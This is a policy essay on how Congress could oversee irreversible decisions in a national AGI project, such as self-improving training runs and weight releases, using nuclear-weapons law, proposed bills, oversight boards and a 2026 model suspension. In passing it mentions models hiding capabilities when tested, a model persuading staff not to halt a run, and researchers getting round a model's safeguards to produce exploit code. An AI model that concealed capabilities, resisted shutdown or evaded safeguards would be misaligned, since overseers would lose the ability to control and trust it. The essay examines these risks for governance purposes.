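Congress has argued since the early 1970s over another irreversible decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The president can order it without anyone else's consent, and a later vote cannot undo it.

In April 1972, the Senate was debating an early version of the war powers law. J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed an amendment requiring Congress's explicit approval before a president used nuclear weapons, except in response to a nuclear attack or an irrevocable launch. At the time, the United States and its European allies relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to deter a Soviet invasion with conventional forces. The Senate rejected the amendment by a wide margin. The law Congress enacted the following year has no separate rule for nuclear weapons, so a president who started a nuclear war would have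 48 hours to report it and 60 days to obtain approval.

Jeremy Stone, who led the Federation of American Scientists, returned to the problem in his 1984 *Foreign Policy* article "Presidential First Use Is Unlawful." He argued that permission to fight a conventional war does not include permission to turn it into a nuclear one, since that would be a new and much larger decision. He accepted that the whole Congress could not meet and vote in the middle of a crisis, so he proposed that the president should need the consent of a committee of congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first.

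Stone's proposal was quick enough to be practical, but it conflicted with *INS v. Chadha*, which the Supreme Court had decided the year before. A committee that grants or withholds consent on behalf of Congress bypasses the vote of both houses and the president's signature. Congress still writes committee-approval clauses into spending laws, and agencies often respect them because they need the committees' goodwill the next year. A president on the brink of nuclear war would have much less reason to respect such a clause.

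The current proposal is the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced it in 2016 and have reintroduced it in later Congresses, but no version has become law. It would forbid the government to spend money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and the declaration expressly authorised such a strike. Because a declaration of war needs both houses, the bill avoids Stone's difficulty. But that process is slower, so in a crisis lasting hours the bill would in effect ban a first strike unless Congress had foreseen the crisis and already voted.

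Fulbright, Stone, and Markey and Lieu all distinguished striking first from striking back. Retaliation cannot wait for a vote, and by then the enemy has already ended the peace that a vote might have preserved. An AI statute could make the same distinction by letting officials respond at once to something a rival has actually done. But a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake, while a report that another country has begun a self-improving run may rest on one informant and a satellite picture of a data centre.

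For more than fifty years Congress has declined to require its own consent before a president starts a nuclear war, the most plainly irreversible act available to the office. It may not insist on a vote over an AI model's weights either, although writing such a rule into a new programme's founding statute would be easier than taking away a power that presidents have held since 1945.

### The commander in chief

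Opponents of these nuclear bills usually begin with Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. In their view, once the country is lawfully at war, the president has the authority to choose weapons and targets, and Congress cannot forbid a particular strike any more than it can tell a general when to attack. Many also argue that allies and enemies will be less likely to believe a president's threats if they know he must wait for a vote.

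Supporters answer that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise armies and to make rules for the armed forces. Congress also decides which weapons to buy. If it can refuse to pay for a bomb, they argue, it can pay for one on condition that the president asks its permission before using it first.

Robert Jackson, who had cleared the destroyer deal, later supplied the framework that lawyers on both sides use. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Jackson, by then a justice, wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, because he must then rely on powers that belong to him alone. Presidents occasionally win such cases. In 2015 the Court held that Congress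 could not dictate how the executive recognises foreign governments.

The commander-in-chief argument is stronger for some decisions in a national AGI project than for others. Bombing a rival's data centre is a military act, and a president would probably insist that Congress could not make him wait. But publishing the weights of a model the government owns disposes of federal property, which Article IV of the Constitution gives Congress the power to control. A training run spends money that Congress has appropriated. Seizing a private laboratory resembles President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1952 because Congress had not authorized it. A founding statute would therefore be constitutionally stronger if it set conditions on property and money rather than giving orders to the armed forces.

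Courts may never settle the question, so in practice the president's own lawyers would decide first whether he had to obey.

### A law for each deployment

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes a general procedure for the government's use of AI. Congress would list certain areas of government as "Protected Use Cases" and forbid the executive from using AI in them. To lift the prohibition for one system, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the system and its safeguards, who could use it and for what, and which changes the executive could make later. The two branches would negotiate, and Congress would then pass an ordinary law allowing only that deployment. Since both houses would vote and the president would sign, the procedure avoids the objection to Stone's committee. If Congress did not act on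 a proposal, the prohibition would stay in place.

O'Keefe worries most about the abuse of power at home. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, and they have less protection from prosecution than a president does. Developers could build AI systems that always obey, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department. The Senate confirms department heads because so much depends on them, and O'Keefe thinks Congress should examine such systems with similar care. He thinks rules written in advance would leave gaps, because engineers make many design choices that no legislator can foresee. Assessing claims about one particular system is much easier.

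He would reserve the procedure for uses that threaten the constitutional order and "for which after-the-fact remedies are limited". His example is a system that combines data the government has lawfully collected, looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Officials could aim it at the president's opponents and spare his friends, and defendants can rarely prove that prosecutors singled them out. His other candidates are domestic intelligence work and the use of troops inside the country.

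Officials who wilfully broke the prohibition would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would companies that wilfully helped them. O'Keefe compares these penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which punishes federal employees for spending more than Congress has appropriated. The penalties would apply to the people who carry out an order, which matters when the president has little to fear from the courts. Approvals could also carry expiry dates, or lapse if the executive failed to keep a required safeguard in place.

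O'Keefe concedes that perhaps the most compelling objection is that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that he would be asking it to form detailed views about complicated machines. He replies that the executive will automate its work anyway, and that he can hardly imagine this going well without much stronger oversight. He adds that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the number of soldiers and their daily rations, and that today's Congress still involves itself in major weapons purchases.

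O'Keefe's remedy is a new office, which he provisionally calls the Congressional AI Research Office. Its permanent technical experts would work in separate majority and minority teams, with some shared staff for less partisan work. They would examine tests by agencies and outside evaluators, and sometimes run their own. Cleared staff would review classified proposals, and members could try out prototypes in a secure setting. He does not want Congress to depend on executive bodies for this advice. He admits that the office is "unlikely to wake Congress from its current slumber".

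In the worked example, better advice would help Congress catch more unsafe releases and block fewer safe ones. It would do less to prevent partisan voting. An opposition party might reject a safe system to deny the president a success, and the president's party might approve an unsafe one. Dividing the staff by party would give each side experts it trusts, but those experts could also supply arguments for what their side already meant to do.

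For a national AGI project, the most important part of the proposal is its exception for testing and development. O'Keefe would have Congress approve these in advance, because the executive cannot describe a system precisely until it has built and tested one. He recognizes that officials might stretch the exception to evade the rule, but he considers a careful definition "a manageable legislative drafting task". The exception does little damage with surveillance software, since the danger begins when officials use the software on the public. In a self-improving run, the danger may arise during development, before anyone has proposed a deployment. Under the exception, officials could start and finish such a run without asking Congress.

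His list of uses also leaves out publishing weights and giving them to an ally. These gaps make sense because his purpose is to protect people from their own government. Anyone who copied his text into the founding statute of an AGI project would have to fill the gaps.

### Banning the act altogether

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill covers development and would provide no approval procedure for the most powerful systems, so anyone who wanted to build one would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

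The bill defines superintelligence as either AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or AI that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that the bill would outlaw building, deploying, acquiring and distributing such systems.

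*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier one-page summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, used a wider definition. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. That would have covered any AGI. The introduced version covers only systems that outperform people or are dangerous enough to meet its other definition. The project that the US-China Commission recommended in 2024 would be illegal under either wording, because the Commission's goal went beyond human-level AI.

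Officials would have trouble applying this part of the law beforehand, because nobody can be sure that a model will outperform people in most domains until its developers have trained and tested it, and by then they have already broken the law. The bill deals with this partly through a temporary pause on "advanced" systems, which Stan reports as those trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate that total before a run begins. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably exceeded it, so the pause would cover much more than the systems the sponsors fear most.

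The pause would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, so a president who wanted to end it would have to build the regulator first. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

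The bill also covers the gap that O'Keefe's exception leaves. Roll Call reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Stan describes the last item more mildly, as a warning sign for regulators to watch. Casar's description is closer to a ban. In the press release that appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he lists AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans" among the things the bill would halt immediately. On that reading, nobody could lawfully start a self-improving run.

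Only the outright ban would keep the decision with Congress. Below the level of superintelligence, approval would come from a cabinet department, whose secretary the president appoints and can dismiss. This might be a real check on a private company. But if a national AGI project applied, one part of the executive branch would be asking another for permission, and an impatient president could replace a secretary who refused.

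Government lawyers might also argue that the ban does not bind the government. According to the press release, it applies to any "person or entity". In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court presumed that the word "person" in a statute leaves out the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. "Entity" is broader, but a drafter who wanted to stop a federal project would do better to name federal agencies.

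An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company could lose its authorisation to operate. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and others who break the law recklessly, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet or made inoperative, and it would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying the last copy of a model is also irreversible, but the sponsors would leave that decision to officials.

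The irreversibility effect supports the pause more clearly than the ban. A pause keeps open the choice to build later, once people know more, whereas a permanent ban assumes that the answer will still be No whatever they learn. Any later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, though. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because it would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). He was responding to the announcement in early September, before the sponsors had introduced the bill. His objection fits the worked example, in which blocking a safe release loses the whole 100, but it is weaker against a short pause, which only delays the benefits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and said he was excited about AI's possible uses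 in medicine.

A ban in one country may also move the work elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy and support export controls in the meantime. If a rival went ahead anyway, the loss from the pause would exceed the 10 in the example, and nobody can say by how much.

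Some of the bill's support comes from inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

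The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to bring it back when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, so they will then decide which bills come to a vote. President Trump has resisted calls for much lighter regulation, but he could still veto the bill.

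## The case for approving in advance, with conditions or through a standing board

Congress can also vote before an emergency. In the statute founding a national AGI project, it could decide which urgent acts officials may take and what evidence they need first. Where nobody can specify the evidence in advance, Congress could empower a small board to approve or refuse an act within hours. Supporters of this middle position accept that a later vote cannot recall published weights and that both houses may be too slow to vote in a crisis.

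An advance authorisation might let officials open a hosted model to hospitals for thirty days if the health department has declared an epidemic, an outside laboratory has tested whether the model helps people build weapons, and the operator has shown that it can cut off access within an hour. People with no stake in the decision could check each condition, and the thirty-day limit would reduce the harm from a mistake.

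Legislators would find it much harder to write such a clause for a self-improving run, because they would have to name the test results that show a run to be safe, and researchers do not yet agree on the tests. For such decisions, a board that can weigh new evidence looks more practical than a list of conditions.

### A board with the power to refuse

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a standing board in detail in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it should. Technical experts would sit on the board under civilian leadership, and Congress would give it authority by statute so that the project's managers could not overrule it.

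The board would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether staff could use a finished model for particular kinds of research. It would also vote before a model gained access to further systems, data or computing resources. Its members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the majority required could depend on whether the project can undo the decision. A simple majority could approve a new testing method or a change to the reporting rules. Decisions that might be irreversible would need a supermajority. Her examples are putting a newly trained model to work inside the project and resuming training after a pause.

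The board Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be stronger than most of its predecessors. The Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the president on atomic energy, had no binding powers, and the four physicists who advised it were not full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants, and the department must respond to the board's recommendations but may reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest comparison, because its five members make binding rules for reactors.

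She would limit the board to technical safety, partly to avoid giving a few experts too much power. It could halt a model's development or deployment, but it would not decide how to use AI against a rival or how to negotiate after a halt. She concedes that the boundary is blurred, since fear of losing a race may change how much risk members accept. The limit would also leave some of the eight decisions uncovered. The board would rule on a self-improving run but not on bombing a foreign data centre, and probably not on giving an ally a copy of the weights for diplomatic reasons.

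The president and Senate might also struggle to find suitable members. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. She therefore suggests choosing people with specific knowledge of these dangers, and recruiting them from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent research groups such as METR. But the same survey found that experts who knew these concepts also tended to see more risk. Choosing members for their knowledge would therefore partly determine how they voted, and senators who wanted the project to move quickly might object.

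### Easy to stop and hard to start

In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could order an immediate halt to a training run. Senior staff would take turns as the one person responsible for carrying out the order. Whoever was on duty would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of a halt.

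The person who called the halt would have to justify it. The project's compliance and risk monitoring teams might receive a report within the hour. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch would be told within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and if the concern was still unresolved, the board would decide whether to resume. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

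A spy or a disgruntled employee could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a weaker version in which staff ask the two teams for a pause and get a quick review. But she notes that nobody knows how fast a dangerous model might get out of control, so the most cautious policy is to let everyone stop a run and require senior approval after an hour.

The president could also order a halt. Because the data centres would have no outside connection, he could not use a remote switch and would have to go through the same designated person. For warnings from the data centres to the president, Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a government alert system for urgent intelligence set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

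Halting a run is well suited to advance authorisation, because Congress can easily describe the act and engineers can usually reverse it. Repeated false alarms could still reduce the project's lead, but an hour's pause is worth accepting for the time to check.

The project would need the approval of a supermajority of the board at each of several stages. The board would vote first before pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and then before post-training, when engineers refine its behaviour. It would vote again before anyone used the model inside the project, and each time the project wanted to expand the model's permissions.

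Before each vote, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Nuclear engineers already make similar arguments. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, US regulators require a reactor's design to show that a large-scale core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. A separate team that does not manage the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.

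The weakest part of this design is the evidence it relies on. Hastings-Woodhouse believes nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and hide what they can do. She would still hold the project to the standard, and concludes that pauses "are likely to be necessary".

A president who created the project to win a race would probably not accept a long pause. The board would then face pressure to lower its standard until approval became a formality. Her design therefore works best if methods for testing models improve about as fast as the models themselves.

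### Notice or consent

Four existing American rules require officials to do something before an act that may have lasting effects. They differ in who, if anyone, can refuse.

| Rule | What must happen first | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, section 123 | The president puts a nuclear cooperation agreement before Congress for a total of 90 days of session | Congress, by passing a law; some agreements need a law approving them |
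| Covert action statute | The president tells the intelligence committees, or eight congressional leaders in extraordinary cases | Nobody in Congress |
| Presidential Directive NSC-25 (1977) and its 1963 predecessor | An agency sends plans for an experiment with possible large-scale effects to the White House for review | The president |
| National Environmental Policy Act | An agency studies the effects, including "irreversible and irretrievable commitments" of resources | Nobody, though a court can send the agency back to finish the study |

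The nuclear rule is the only one that gives Congress a real chance to refuse. If an agreement meets nine conditions meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, it takes effect after the waiting period unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president waives any of the conditions, the agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it. India had tested nuclear weapons and kept some of its reactors closed to international inspectors, so its agreement needed a vote, which Congress held in 2008.

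Congress can also approve an agreement with conditions. In 1985 it approved a nuclear agreement with China but barred exports under it until the president certified specific facts, including some about China's policy on spreading nuclear weapons. No president did so until 1998, so the conditions Congress had set in advance blocked exports for twelve years.

A similar rule could govern sharing weights with an ally. One of the nine conditions lets the United States demand its nuclear material back if the partner tests a weapon, but this would not work for weights. Inspectors can weigh and count uranium, whereas an ally could return its copy of the weights and secretly keep another. Congress would therefore have to stop a bad agreement during the waiting period, before the weights are shared. Ninety days of session is too long to wait in an emergency, so Congress would also need a shorter period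 for urgent cases.

The covert action statute is much faster but weaker. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines a covert action as an activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role, and excludes traditional military activities. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that the rules extend to cyber operations used in a covert action, so they could apply to secretly sabotaging a rival's data centre.

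Before a covert action begins, the president must sign a written "finding" that it is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security, and report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances he may notify only eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He can also notify Congress after the operation begins, if he does so "in a timely fashion" and gives his reasons for the delay.

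Congress wrote this text in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair. President Reagan had signed a finding on 17 January 1986 authorizing secret missile transfers to Iran. Several months later, the Congressional Research Service (2006) reports, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee and CIA director William Casey signed an agreement on prior notice that covered the first supply of significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. The senators still did not know about the missiles. Congress learned of them in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

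Reagan had also signed an earlier finding that tried to approve a shipment after the fact. In the 1991 law, Congress barred presidents from using a finding to authorise a covert action that has already occurred. If there is no time to write a finding, someone must record the president's decision as he makes it, and he must put it into a written finding within 48 hours. No one may spend government money on a covert action without a finding.

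The eight leaders receive only notice. They can object in private and later press for budget cuts, but they cannot stop the operation or openly ask colleagues for help. The Congressional Research Service reports that observers described notices in an earlier period as oral and often cursory. To give notice, a president must still put his reasons in writing before he acts, and an AI statute could require at least that for the fastest decisions.

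The White House has also made rules for its own agencies. President Kennedy set the pattern in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963). An agency planning a large experiment that might have "significant or protracted effects" on the environment had to tell the president's science adviser early enough for the White House to change or cancel it. If the effects might be harmful, the agency needed the president's approval before going ahead. The rule also applied when others might allege such effects, even if the agency was sure they were wrong. This provision would suit a national AGI project, whose engineers may be confident that a run is safe.

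Kennedy's rule was weakest for experiments with major national security implications, because the national security adviser decided case by case how the review would work. A national AGI project would probably have fallen into this category.

President Carter's NSC-25, of 14 December 1977, covered the same kinds of experiment and also launches of nuclear systems into space. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that it effectively required presidential approval for every such launch. According to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions*, a panel from the Defense and Energy Departments and NASA evaluated the mission's nuclear safety, and the head of the agency sponsoring the launch then asked the president for permission.

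*Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (White House, 2019), a memorandum from President Trump, replaced only the paragraph on launches. It sorts government launches into three tiers by hazard. The head of the sponsoring agency can approve launches in the lower two tiers, but must first consider an outside safety review for those in the middle tier. A launch moves to the top tier if it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of exposing any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, or if it carries a reactor that uses anything but low-enriched uranium. The president must authorise top-tier launches, though his science office can do so for civilian missions.

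An AI statute would need something close to this sorting, with more dangerous acts going to more senior officials under rules that everyone knows beforehand. But the tiers depend on numbers that engineers can estimate from decades of work on nuclear fuel and rocket accidents. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating the chance that a self-improving run goes wrong, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that both AI experts and professional forecasters disagree widely about such risks. A president can also rewrite his own directive at any time, so Congress would have to put any tiers into law.

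Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, an agency must describe the likely effects and any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Since 2023 this phrase has covered only federal resources. The agency does not need consent under the act. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the act forbids only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has done its study properly may go ahead with a harmful project.

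Judges applying the act have developed a practical test for when a commitment becomes irreversible. In the 1980s, federal appeals courts ruling on oil and gas leases in national forests treated the sale of a lease as the irreversible step if the government kept only the right to impose precautions. If the government kept the right to forbid all drilling on the land, the sale was not yet irreversible, and the full study could wait.

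A court could ask the same question about a hosted model. The decision stays open if the contract lets the government end a user's access at any time, but if it guarantees access for five years and limits the government to setting safety conditions, officials give up much of the decision when they sign it.

### Blank cheques

An advance authorisation can easily become too broad. A notorious example is the one Congress passed on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It let the president use force against the nations, organisations or people that "he determines" had planned or aided the attacks or sheltered those responsible. It named no country or enemy and had no end date. Barbara Lee, the only member of either house to vote against it, called it a blank cheque.

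Congress had rejected an even broader White House draft, which would have let the president use force to pre-empt any future terrorism. But successive presidents used the narrower text more broadly than most members had expected, relying on it for operations in well over a dozen countries. In 2014 the Obama administration cited it for the war against Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it in Syria. Congress had also declared that the authorisation satisfied the War Powers Resolution, so the resolution's sixty-day limit never applied to operations the authorisation covered.

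This way of authorising war has become normal. According to *Delegating War Powers*, a law review article on the history of the practice, every major American war in the sixty years before the article was published rested on an authorisation that left the president to decide whether to fight. Early Congresses delegated this power rarely and narrowly, and broad authorisations became accepted only during the Cold War.

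An AI statute could repeat the mistake. Suppose Congress let the president start a self-improving run "if he determines that a foreign power is about to start one". The person who wants to start the run would also decide whether the condition had been met. He could rely on secret intelligence that few others had seen, and he might use the permission again years later against a different country.

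Careful drafting can reduce the danger. Congress could specify what evidence is needed, require someone outside the project to confirm it, and let each authorisation cover one run and then expire. Expiry dates are only a partial remedy, because Congress has repeatedly renewed surveillance powers shortly before or soon after they lapsed. Tight conditions also leave officials without authority in an unforeseen emergency.

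Narrow drafting may also help in court. At present, Congress can delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the president, and judges rarely find that it has failed to do so. *Delegating War Powers* describes a movement on the Supreme Court for a stricter test, which Justice Neil Gorsuch set out in a 2019 dissent. Some who favour a stricter test would exempt foreign affairs. Whether an AI race counts as foreign affairs is debatable, but a statute with specific conditions would be more likely to survive either way.

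Congress need not write the founding statute of a national AGI project in a hurry, which is a reason to set the rules early. Members drafted the 2001 authorisation, by contrast, within days of an attack, when few of them wanted to refuse the president anything.

### Who checks the conditions

Someone other than the president must decide whether the conditions hold. Congress cannot give that power to one of its own committees, because the Supreme Court held legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha*. This leaves courts, which usually defer to presidents on national security, or a board. A board can protect the country from a president's mistakes only if he cannot fire its members for refusing him.

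In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the last two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Under the commission's statute he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he did not accuse them of any of these. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional.

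Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, so he must be able to dismiss the people who use it for him. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases under them and sues companies, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the members of such bodies from dismissal. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

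Hastings-Woodhouse published her design nine months before this decision. She suggested modelling appointments to her board on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, two agencies whose members Congress had protected from dismissal without cause. Trump had already removed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Such protections now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

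The ruling has limits, but they probably would not protect the independence of an AGI board that could refuse approval. The justices allowed that some offices might have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that only help Congress legislate. A board that inspected the project and reported to Congress might therefore keep its independence. But it could not refuse approval, so the country would lose the protection of prior consent.

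The same majority is unlikely to accept a stronger board on the grounds that it would supervise the government's own work, whereas the Federal Trade Commission regulates private businesses. A board that could stop a federal research programme would be intervening in the "general administrative control" that Roberts reserved to the president.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the clearest exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day and also written by Roberts, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. The Congressional Research Service attributes the result to the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the first national banks. A board that Congress created for AI would have no such history.

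### Making dismissal less useful

Congress can still make dismissing board members less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service lists tools that the Court has left in place, including Senate confirmation, a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present), and supermajority voting requirements. The wording of the voting rule would matter greatly.

Suppose that the board has five seats and that the president wants to start a run. Three members support him and two do not. He dismisses the two opponents, and the outcome depends on how Congress wrote the rule:

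- If approval needs four votes out of all five seats, the remaining three members cannot approve the run. The president must persuade the Senate to confirm at least one new member who will vote for it.
- If approval needs four fifths of the members present, the remaining three can approve the run unanimously that afternoon.

A rule that counts every seat, filled or not, protects the country only if the project needs the board's approval to continue. If a run could continue until four members voted to stop it, the same dismissals would leave too few members to halt it. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints avoid this problem because a run cannot move to its next stage without new approval.

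Dismissals can leave a board without the quorum it needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board, which hears disputes between employers and unions, had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one of them, Gwynne Wilcox, in January. This was bad for workers with complaints, but an AGI project that needed a board's approval to move on would stay at its last approved stage if the board lost its quorum.

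These rules have drawbacks too. An empty board would block safe runs as well as dangerous ones, and a few senators could keep it empty for reasons unrelated to AI. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures may limit an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all. The rules also offer little protection if the president's party controls the Senate and will confirm anyone he nominates. Board members who want to keep their jobs may give in to him before he dismisses anyone.

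Finally, a president might order the project's engineers to ignore the board. Congress could respond with a rule like the one for covert action, which bars spending government money until the required document exists. Any official who paid for computing time without the board's approval would then be personally breaking the law and would have to trust the president to pardon them.

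## Deployed models and released weights: what can be taken back

Whether officials need a board, a vote or only a deadline depends on what they could still undo afterwards. Undoing a decision about a finished model can mean ending everyone's access to it. It can also mean reversing what people did with the model, or learned from it, while they had it. An operator can end access to a hosted model in an evening, but nobody has a dependable way to recall public weights. In both cases, some of what people did or learned cannot be reversed.

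### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The best evidence on hosted models comes from June 2026, when the US government forced a leading model out of service and then allowed it back. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic opened Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

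At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatening criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

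The outage tracker IsDown (2026) lists Anthropic's public notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. The newsletter AI Central reports in *Grounded* that by 9:59 pm Eastern time, software that called either model received an error message. Amazon's cloud service also cut off all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

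Accounts of the government's reason differ. Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence (published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

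Anthropic traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. By its account, many of them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position, but the letter was not an independent test of the result.

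On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He did not call the order a mistake. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

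An operator can therefore withdraw a hosted model within hours if it controls every copy and obeys an order at once. Anthropic obeyed although it disagreed with the order and the order's legal basis was doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the export rules do not cover remote use of AI models. A company that went to court first might have kept its model running for weeks. A government that owned the model would not face that delay, though its contractors would still have to carry out the order.

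The case is just as useful for judging orders to stop. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the government shut down a product for little gain, but the mistake was reversible because the weights stayed on the servers and the company could restore the model the day after the controls ended. The episode lasted less than a third of a sixty-day clock.

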